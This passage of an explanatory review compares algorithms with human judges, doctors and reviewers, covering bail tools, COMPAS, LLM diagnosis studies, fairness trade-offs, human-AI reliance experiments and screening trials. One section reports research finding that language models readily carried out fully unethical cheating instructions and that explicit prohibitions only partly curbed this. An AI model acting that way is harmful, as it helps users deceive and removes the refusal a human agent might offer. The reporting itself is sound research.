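These estimates face a serious difficulty because researchers can look up what released defendants did, but cannot know what jailed defendants would have done. The algorithm would free some defendants whom the judges jailed, perhaps for good reasons that the data do not record. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine judges who jail every young defendant with a certain gang tattoo. An algorithm that uses only age would learn about young defendants from those who were released, none of whom have the tattoo, and would underestimate the danger of releasing those who do.

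The researchers first responded by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so the two groups see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released a share 6.6 percentage points lower. The researchers took the defendants whom the lenient judges had released and simulated jailing more of them in order of predicted risk. Because these defendants' behaviour after release was on record, the simulation didn't require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved.

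If the stricter judges had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, all their additional detentions could have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants. Only about a third did. By jailing more people, these judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Jailing the same number in that order would have reduced them by 20.1 percent.

To estimate the effect of releasing people as well, the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes for jailed defendants. They first assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They then tried a much harsher assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. Even then, the algorithm kept 58.3 percent of its estimated reduction in missed court dates and 44.2 percent of its estimated reduction in jailing, leaving cuts of about 14 and 19 percent.

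The results are strong evidence that the algorithm ranked defendants better than the judges did, even though the judges already received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist. The simulation assumes that judges follow every recommendation the algorithm makes, so the results do not show how much a court would gain by adopting it.

### COMPAS and untrained people

Algorithms compare less favorably with people in the case of COMPAS, the commercial tool whose score appeared in Eric Loomis's sentencing report. It uses 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail, to produce a score from 1 to 10, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found it no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A simple formula that used two facts about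 each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Their average accuracy was 62 percent, compared with 65 percent for the COMPAS algorithm.

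Lin and colleagues suspected that this set-up helped the participants. The descriptions left out irrelevant detail, about half the defendants reoffended, and instant feedback let people learn from each answer. Judges rarely have these advantages. For example, a judge who jails a defendant never finds out how he would have behaved if released. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with 645 people, varying the feedback, the amount of information and the share of defendants who reoffended. The table gives the accuracy of each method on the Florida data that Dressel and Farid had used. The last column shows the accuracy of predicting that no one would reoffend.

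| Outcome to predict | Share re-arrested | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | "No" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any re-arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| Re-arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

COMPAS was far more accurate than people at predicting violent crime, but predicting that no one would commit a violent crime was just as accurate as COMPAS. The same problem arises with rare diseases. A more useful measure is whether a method ranks risky people above safe ones.

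Lin and colleagues compared human and algorithmic predictions of which offenders would return to prison, using data from a southwestern state where 9 percent did. They gave participants ten additional facts about each offender, on subjects such as work and drug use. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned to prison, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. An established risk tool, the LSI-R, placed 74 percent of them in its riskiest half, and the researchers' own statistical model placed 80 percent there. The additional facts improved the model's rankings but made little or no difference to the participants' rankings.

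The original result holds under its own conditions, but those conditions were unusually favorable to the human participants. Both studies tested members of the public, who had no courtroom experience and could not question a defendant, so the studies show less about judges than the New York study does. However, they show that a long questionnaire and a secret formula do not guarantee a good prediction.

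### Language models on test cases

Diagnosis is well suited to comparing human and algorithmic accuracy because later tests often reveal what was wrong with the patient. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested an early release of OpenAI's o1 model on several collections of written cases. Most of the doctors' scores used for comparison came from other studies.

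The hardest set of cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes puzzling cases for doctors to discuss. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3 percent of 143 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 52 percent. It did better than the doctors on the 101 cases for which the researchers had a comparison. Its training data might have included some of the published cases, but its accuracy was 79.8 percent on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5 percent on later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

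On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89 percent, against 34 percent for doctors using ordinary reference sources. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, the model scored 97 percent and doctors scored 74 percent, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses nobody should miss.

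In another comparison, the model and 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated the probability that a patient had a disease, before and after a test result. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than the model's, as one would expect if noise affects clinicians the way it affects judges.

In all these cases, a clinician had already decided which facts were worth writing down. That makes a model's task easier, because much of a doctor's skill lies in knowing what to ask and what to look for. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that tidy cases may overstate how well a model would perform on ordinary records.

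### Language models and real patients

They therefore also used the unedited records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The full o1 model and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points in a patient's stay. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told whether a doctor or the model had written them, and could almost never tell. The table shows how often the lists from the model and from each doctor contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

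| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, when a nurse first assesses the patient | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients first arrived and their records contained the least information, o1 was right about 9 more patients than Doctor 1 and 13 more than Doctor 2. By admission, o1 led Doctor 1 by only 2 patients. Doctor 1 led Doctor 2 by 7, so a comparison with two other doctors might have given a different result.

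The doctors in this test also worked from text alone. In an emergency room they would have seen how ill a patient looked and heard how distressed he was. The study's early version was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024). The version in *Science* drops the word "superhuman" and describes the emergency test as a proof of concept. Newer models have since replaced o1, though, so these figures may understate what current systems can do.

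*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) tested a model that questioned patients itself. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with appointments at a Boston clinic described their problems before their visits in a text chat with AMIE, a system that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and its top three suggestions included it in 75 percent. Evaluators who did not know the source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the clinic's staff, but they rated the staff's treatment plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

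The AMIE clinic study is better evidence than a test case of how a model handles real people, but weaker evidence of whether AMIE or clinicians diagnose better. The clinic's staff received AMIE's conversation with the patient and its list of diagnoses before the visit, so their diagnoses were not independent of it. The final diagnosis came from the patient's chart eight weeks later, which those visits had helped to shape. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health.

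### Predicting the wrong thing well

A correct diagnosis is only part of good care. Peter Brodeur, who helped lead both studies, warned in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might name the right disease but also recommend needless tests that could harm the patient. Researchers who score only the diagnosis would count such a case as a success.

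The best-known example of the problem is a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower priority than their illnesses warranted.

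Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $7,000, because she has trouble getting appointments. A program that ranked patients by predicted cost would place her lower, even if it predicted both figures to the dollar. More data would not fix this, and an accuracy test would not reveal it, because the test would also compare the predictions with costs, so someone has to notice that cost and illness are different.

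Predictions of crime have the same problem. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the COMPAS study counted any new misdemeanour or felony as reoffending, however minor. Kleinberg and colleagues tested the choice of target in New York. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have reduced re-arrests for violent crime by 15 percent, because the same people tend to be at high risk of both. An algorithm trained to predict murder, rape and robbery would have cut those crimes by 57.3 percent with the same number of people in jail. Predicting missed court dates was therefore not harmful in this case, but it would have missed most of the possible reduction in serious violence.

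They warn against applying their result to sentencing, because a sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which their data do not measure. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than any judge, the judges' sentences could still be right.

### Populations that differ or change

An algorithm's accuracy also depends on the people it is used on. In the data that Lin and colleagues used, 48 percent of the Florida defendants were re-arrested, compared with 29 percent of offenders in a midwestern state. Suppose that people who were re-arrested had similar records in both places, and that people who were not did too. If a court in the midwestern state used a score fitted to the Florida cases, the score would then overestimate the risk of re-arrest.

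A defendant whom the score put at 50 percent would have odds of re-arrest of 1 to 1 in Florida. Adjusting for the midwestern rate multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two places' overall odds, (0.29/0.71) ÷ (0.48/0.52), or about 0.44. His real chance of re-arrest would be about 31 percent. A judge whose threshold was 40 percent would jail him because of a figure that was correct in Florida. The same error can occur within one city if crime falls after the designers collect their data.

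People also cope badly with such differences. Lin and colleagues repeatedly told participants how many offenders reoffended, but participants still overestimated the risk when the rate was low. A formula is easier to correct with new outcome data than a person's habits of judgment. But if a court jails everyone above a certain score, it can't observe what those people would have done if released, so it loses some of the data it needs to check the algorithm.

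### Unequal errors

Overall accuracy can hide differences between groups. IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime* cites earlier research suggesting that COMPAS overpredicted reoffending among Black defendants and underpredicted it among white ones. Dressel and Farid found the program no fairer than their untrained participants. There are several ways to measure whether an algorithm treats both groups equally, and they can conflict.

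Precision is the share of people an algorithm flags as dangerous who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders it fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Suppose an algorithm has a precision of 60 percent and a miss rate of 35 percent in each of two groups of 3,000 people. Half of Group A and 40 percent of Group B would reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
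|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Would not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Reoffenders flagged (65 percent) | 975 | 780 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 650 | 520 |
| Precision | 975/1,625 = 60% | 780/1,300 = 60% |
| False-positive rate | 650/1,500 = 43% | 520/1,800 = 29% |

A harmless person in Group A is therefore about one and a half times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in Group B. No one designed the algorithm to do this. If b is the share of a group that would reoffend, P the precision and M the miss rate, then

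false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − P)/P × (1 − M).

Suppose two groups reoffend at different rates. If the same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the algorithm misses the same share of reoffenders in both, then its false-positive rates for the two groups must differ. The only exceptions are an algorithm that never flags anyone wrongly and one that catches no reoffenders. This conflict between measures of fairness affects human judges as much as algorithms, though a judge's error rates are harder to see.

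A court could lower Group A's false-positive rate to 29 percent while keeping precision at 60 percent, but only by flagging fewer people in that group. The algorithm would then flag 650 of Group A's reoffenders instead of 975, and its miss rate for the group would rise from 35 to 57 percent. The court would detain about 217 fewer people who would not have reoffended, but it would release 325 more who did reoffend, and some of their victims might also belong to Group A.

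The court could instead flag 260 more harmless members of Group B, which would raise that group's false-positive rate to 43 percent and lower its precision to 50 percent. This would make the two groups' false-positive rates equal without helping anyone in Group A, which suggests that equality on one measure is a poor goal by itself.

In real courts, uneven policing can also make the groups' arrest records differ more than their behaviour does. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) points out that missing outcomes often hamper attempts to measure discrimination in bail decisions. To calculate a false-positive rate, a researcher has to know how many jailed defendants would have behaved well if released.

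A more accurate algorithm would make fewer mistakes in both groups, leaving less inequality to argue about. As long as some mistakes remain, someone has to decide how to distribute them. A person who thinks a flag should imply the same chance of reoffending in both groups will insist on equal precision, while a person who thinks harmless people should face the same risk of jail in both groups will insist on equal false-positive rates. They can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which standard is right, and better predictions of who will reoffend would not resolve that disagreement.

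## Experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

A court or hospital that adopts an accurate system usually leaves the final decision to a person. The separate accuracy of the person and the system doesn't show how well they will do together, because that depends on which advice the person follows. Researchers study this by giving people advice on questions with known answers and recording how they use it.

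### How a reviewer can make an accurate system worse

Suppose an AI system rules on 100 benefit claims and gets 90 right. A human reviewer reads every ruling and may change it. She corrects 4 of the 10 errors but overturns 9 of the 90 correct rulings. That leaves 90 + 4 − 9 = 85 correct rulings, 5 fewer than if she had accepted them all.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This reviewer fell short on both counts, accepting six wrong rulings and overriding nine correct ones. If the files contained evidence that the six were wrong, she showed automation bias, which is accepting a system's output despite such evidence. If she overrode the nine because she tends to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than her own judgment, she showed algorithm aversion. Her problem can't be identified from her final score of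 85, because a reviewer who caught no errors and overrode five correct rulings would get the same score.

She is not bad at noticing errors. She changed 40 percent of the wrong rulings and only 10 percent of the right ones. Let A be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and s the share of its correct rulings that she spoils. Then

final accuracy = A + c(1 − A) − sA,

and she improves on the AI only if c/s is greater than A/(1 − A). When the AI is right 90 percent of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong ruling as a right one. She is only four times as likely. If the AI were right 60 percent of the time, she would need a ratio above 1.5, and she would raise the score from 60 to 70. If it were right 98 percent of the time, she would need a ratio above 49, and she would lower the score to about 89. The same reviewer can therefore help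 a mediocre system and harm an excellent one.

### People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes

In the first of five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people act as a business school's admissions officer. They predicted how well real students had done compared with their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

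People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. The same happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both the model's and the human results saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, though in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

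Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, seeing the model perform lowered their confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, while seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and another person, so pride in their own judgment was not the only cause.

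The model forecast better than the participants, but its forecasts for the business students still missed by about 22 percentiles on average. In nine later studies, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people see a bigger difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than between a bad forecast and a worse one. People therefore favour whichever method seems most likely to be almost exactly right.

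Suppose one forecaster always misses by 10 points, while another is exactly right a quarter of the time and otherwise misses by 20. The second has the larger average error, 15 points. Choosing the second is sensible if only an exact answer is useful, but a mistake if the harm grows in proportion to the error, as it may when a hospital estimates how many beds it will need. Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that people may reject even the best possible algorithm in fields such as investing and medicine, where nobody can predict outcomes exactly.

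### People who have not

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then let them guess again after receiving advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some participants read that it came from other people, and others read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were accurate because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

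The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess)/(advice − first guess).

Someone who guessed 143 pounds, then changed the guess to 153 after receiving advice of 163, would have given the advice a weight of 50 percent. On average, participants gave it 45 percent when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 percent when they thought it came from people. Participants also favoured the algorithm when predicting the popularity of songs (37 percent against 21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38 against 26). The 119 researchers who tried to predict the attraction results expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

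The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People often seem to start with a favourable view of an algorithm and lose confidence in it when they see its errors.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Using the airline task, Logg and colleagues asked people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Eighty-eight percent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment.

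People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it far too little. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that had averaged 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, they should have given the person's advice a weight of about 50 percent and the algorithm's 100 percent, but they gave them 24 and 34 percent, respectively.

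Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public, and the professionals used algorithmic advice less than the public did. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and those who received algorithmic advice made less accurate forecasts than members of the public who received the same advice. The accuracy comparison covers only three forecasts, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

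These experiments mostly used good advice, so participants who followed it more closely usually did better. The experiments do not show whether people who readily accept an algorithm's advice would notice when it was wrong.

### Combining people with AI

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which provided 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare tasks with different scoring systems. A negative number means that the combination did worse.

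| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would have produced better results. That benchmark is demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance which will do better. The gain for creating content could have been due to chance, and only about a tenth of the comparisons involved such tasks.

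Two tasks from one of the experiments show how much the results of using AI advice depend on people's own accuracy. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with help, which was better than either the people or the AI alone.

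By the formula above, people in both tasks had to be about 2.7 times as likely to correct the AI's wrong answers as to change its right ones. Only the people classifying birds did this. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, human review works best on tasks that people already do well without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also mention that people sometimes adopt an AI's suggestion without looking further and sometimes ignore it because they dislike automation.

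Professionals can have the same difficulty. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists used an AI's predictions. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but additional information the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. This assumption can make a doctor too confident when the AI agrees with her, because agreement is weaker evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues report the same findings in a version from August 2026.

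Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless training can correct how radiologists use the predictions. Suppose an AI is right in 78 of the 80 cases where its confidence is high and in 12 of the 20 where it is low, for a total of 90. If a radiologist decides the 20 low-confidence cases alone and gets 15 right, the total rises to 93. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and the radiologist does better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low.

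Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the researchers had divided the work between people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance.

### Language models and explanations

Most of the systems in those experiments were not language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

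AI agents carried out this analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a second agent check further samples, but they warn that agents can misread an experiment or miss a study. Reassuringly, the results resemble those of the earlier analysis, which people did by hand.

The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to how well people did with it. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this finding as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways.

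Even if explanations caused the larger gains, they might not have improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Suppose the benefits reviewer gets 80 of 100 claims right alone and 85 with the AI. The AI then starts explaining its rulings so convincingly that she accepts them all, and her score rises to 90. Her gain over working alone has doubled from 5 to 10 points, but she no longer catches any of its errors. If the AI later became less accurate, she would accept its new mistakes too.

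A better test would measure how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, with and without explanations. An explanation improves reliance if people reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice. Measuring both is particularly important with language models, which can generate plausible reasoning for a wrong answer.

Dividing the work between people and AI, for instance by giving them different parts of a task, was also associated with better results in 2026. This held in comparison with people alone and with whichever did better alone, people or AI. Dividing the work is therefore a more promising way to improve on the AI than explanations are, though it also needs to be tested in controlled experiments.

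### Decisions with a moral side

People may object to an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In research that Chicago Booth summarises, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) asked 700 people to imagine their health insurer was considering using an algorithm for certain decisions about customers' plans. The more morally relevant people found those decisions, the more they intended to switch insurers.

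In another experiment, participants also disliked human decision-makers who chose which medicines to cover by weighing total costs and benefits. The objection is therefore partly to the method. But participants still trusted these people more than an algorithm, so having a person apply the same formula would remove only part of the objection.

Dietvorst advises organisations to consider giving a human the final say when a decision clearly has a moral impact. He thinks this lets them benefit from an algorithm's predictions while making the decision more acceptable. But a person with the final say may also override correct predictions, as in the example of the benefits reviewer. An organisation could reduce this risk by having people decide the moral question, such as how high a defendant's risk must be to justify jail, and leaving the prediction to the algorithm.

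When people are unsure what is right, they may not care whether a moral judgment comes from a human or an AI. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* presented participants with a scenario in which an employee refuses to help a colleague known for selfishness. Most participants rated the refusal as neither good nor bad. They then saw a manager's judgment of it and accepted an AI manager's view about as readily as a human's.

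In a second experiment, participants saw two managers disagree. They favoured the AI only when it approved of the refusal and a human condemned it. They had no clear preference when the human approved and the AI condemned it. The researchers suggest that approval from a human may look like support for revenge, while approval from an AI may seem like the impersonal application of a rule, but they did not measure what participants thought about the managers' motives. The preference also appeared in only one of several comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

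### Delegation and dishonesty

An algorithm can also help people avoid making a moral choice openly. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. According to the preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people requested more cheating when they could set the machine a general goal or choose the examples it learned from, instead of telling it what to do. This happened whether or not they had a choice about delegating.

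A person doing her taxes, for example, might hesitate to tell a program to "leave out my cash income" but feel comfortable telling it to get the largest refund possible. If the program then leaves out the income, she can tell herself she never asked it to. An official does something similar after the fact when she blames a computer for criteria her own department chose.

Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to language models and to human agents. They found that the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions, though people did not always request more cheating from the models than from the human agents. Adding explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

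A person who receives a dishonest instruction can refuse, and replacing her with a machine can remove that safeguard. Accuracy tests would not detect the loss, because a program that follows a dishonest instruction is doing what its user wants. The people in the experiments had something to gain from cheating, so the results apply less to a doctor who uses a system to reach an honest diagnosis.

### What people want humans to decide

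*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors, combines 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. If either condition was missing, they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports, for example, that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large sets of data, and humans for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

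In a meta-analysis of two decades of experiments with 76,142 consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a mild average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. They think this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing fast and is often a product of how researchers study it.

In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) found that participants clearly preferred an AI to a human doctor when they knew that the AI had performed better. They reanalysed data from an earlier paper, which had claimed that patients always prefer a human, and found that this was true only when the two had equally good records.

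People also care about how an AI reasons. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose among three equally accurate kinds of AI. One could not explain itself, one explained reasoning that might seem foreign, and one explained reasoning designed to mirror that of "a thoughtful, informed person". A clear majority chose the third in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, military targeting, the allocation of medical resources and advice on moral dilemmas. The appealing description of the third option may have raised support for it. The survey was a small pilot, and it did not ask whether people would rather have a human decide.

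### Preferences and legitimacy

These preferences matter for legitimacy, which is roughly whether people have good reason to accept an institution's decisions even when they lose. People subject to a court's power cannot take their case elsewhere, so they have some claim to a say in how it decides. If most of them want a judge to hear bail cases, that is a reason to keep judges, even if a program would make fewer errors. The reason isn't conclusive, because the public might also prefer a process that treats an unpopular minority unfairly. Most participants in these studies imagined being customers or patients, and defendants might want something different.

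Preferences are much weaker evidence about whether people or algorithms decide better. Many of Dietvorst's participants chose the forecaster that would earn them less money. In the meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and their co-authors, people were more favourable to AI in countries with low unemployment, and more favourable to robots they could touch than to algorithms, though neither fact has any bearing on whether a diagnosis is correct.

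Preferences can affect results indirectly. A patient who distrusts a program may not take the medicine it recommends, and would then benefit little from its accuracy. A hospital could learn more about how often this happens by comparing patients' health under each arrangement than by asking patients which one they prefer. A court may keep a judge in charge because the public wants one, but it should not claim that her review makes decisions more accurate unless it has counted the errors she corrects and the errors she adds.

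## Trials and records of systems in use

Few institutions have counted how many errors human reviewers correct and how many they introduce. The most reliable way to count them is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns patients or defendants to decisions made with or without the algorithm. If the groups are large, a later difference between them is probably due to the algorithm.

### Breast screening in Sweden

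In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this practice with AI-supported reading among 105,934 women who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

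*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and left radiologists with 44 percent less reading to do. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one.

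Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20 percent higher. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so AI support met that standard, but the observed 12 percent fall could easily be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer correctly got a clear result.

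With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates amount to roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Some might have become dangerous later, while others might never have. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's experts think the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were invasive but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up is needed to show how many women avoided serious illness.

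In the MASAI trial, the software advised radiologists by marking mammograms and replaced some of their work by scoring which ones needed a second reader. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show what would happen if software cleared women by itself. In a separate study of past mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found. A clinic that dismissed every mammogram with a lower score would have missed about one in eight of those cancers.

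### A bail score in Wisconsin and Utah

The Public Safety Assessment has also gone through randomised trials. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the scores and a recommendation only for even-numbered cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* and found little overall effect. The judge released defendants on a signature in 705 of 948 cases with the assessment and 705 of 943 without it.

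*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover two and a half years of cases. The assessment moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, release on a signature fell from 58 to 45 percent. But new criminal activity followed in 28 percent of cases with the assessment and 27 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The assessment also had no detectable effect on missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

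Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may not have distinguished risky defendants from safe ones well, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Requiring cash bail may also have had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to post cash. For everyone else, the choice between the two made no difference to the outcome, so even a perfect prediction could not have improved it.

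The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) estimated how it would have done in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* As in the New York study, some outcomes were missing, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Seeing the algorithm's recommendation had not made the judge more accurate. Following it every time would have been worse than the judge's own decisions, because more people who would have stayed out of trouble without cash bail would have had to post it. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, would also have done worse than the judge.

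This result depends heavily on the cut-off for recommending cash bail. In cases where the judge did not see the assessment, the assessment recommended cash bail 36 percent of the time, and the judge imposed it 25 percent of the time. Only about 5 percent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. When so few people offend, recommending bail more often will usually lead to more mistakes, even if the scores rank defendants well. Dane County could have kept the scores and changed the cut-off to recommend bail less often.

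The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the evidence on violent crime favoured the judge if requiring bail unnecessarily was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed such a crime. Someone who thinks the crime is twice as bad as the unnecessary bail should prefer the judge, but the data are inconclusive for someone who thinks it is four times as bad. Both versions of the paper use only interim data.

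In Utah, judges were harsher than the algorithm. They made their first bail decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. Imai and colleagues' figures imply that when the assessment recommended release without cash, judges imposed cash bail about 80 percent of the time if they had not seen it and 72 percent if they had. Following every recommendation would therefore have meant much less cash bail in Utah but more in Dane County. To learn what replacing its judges would do, a court has to compare the algorithm with its own judges.

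### Judges who override algorithms

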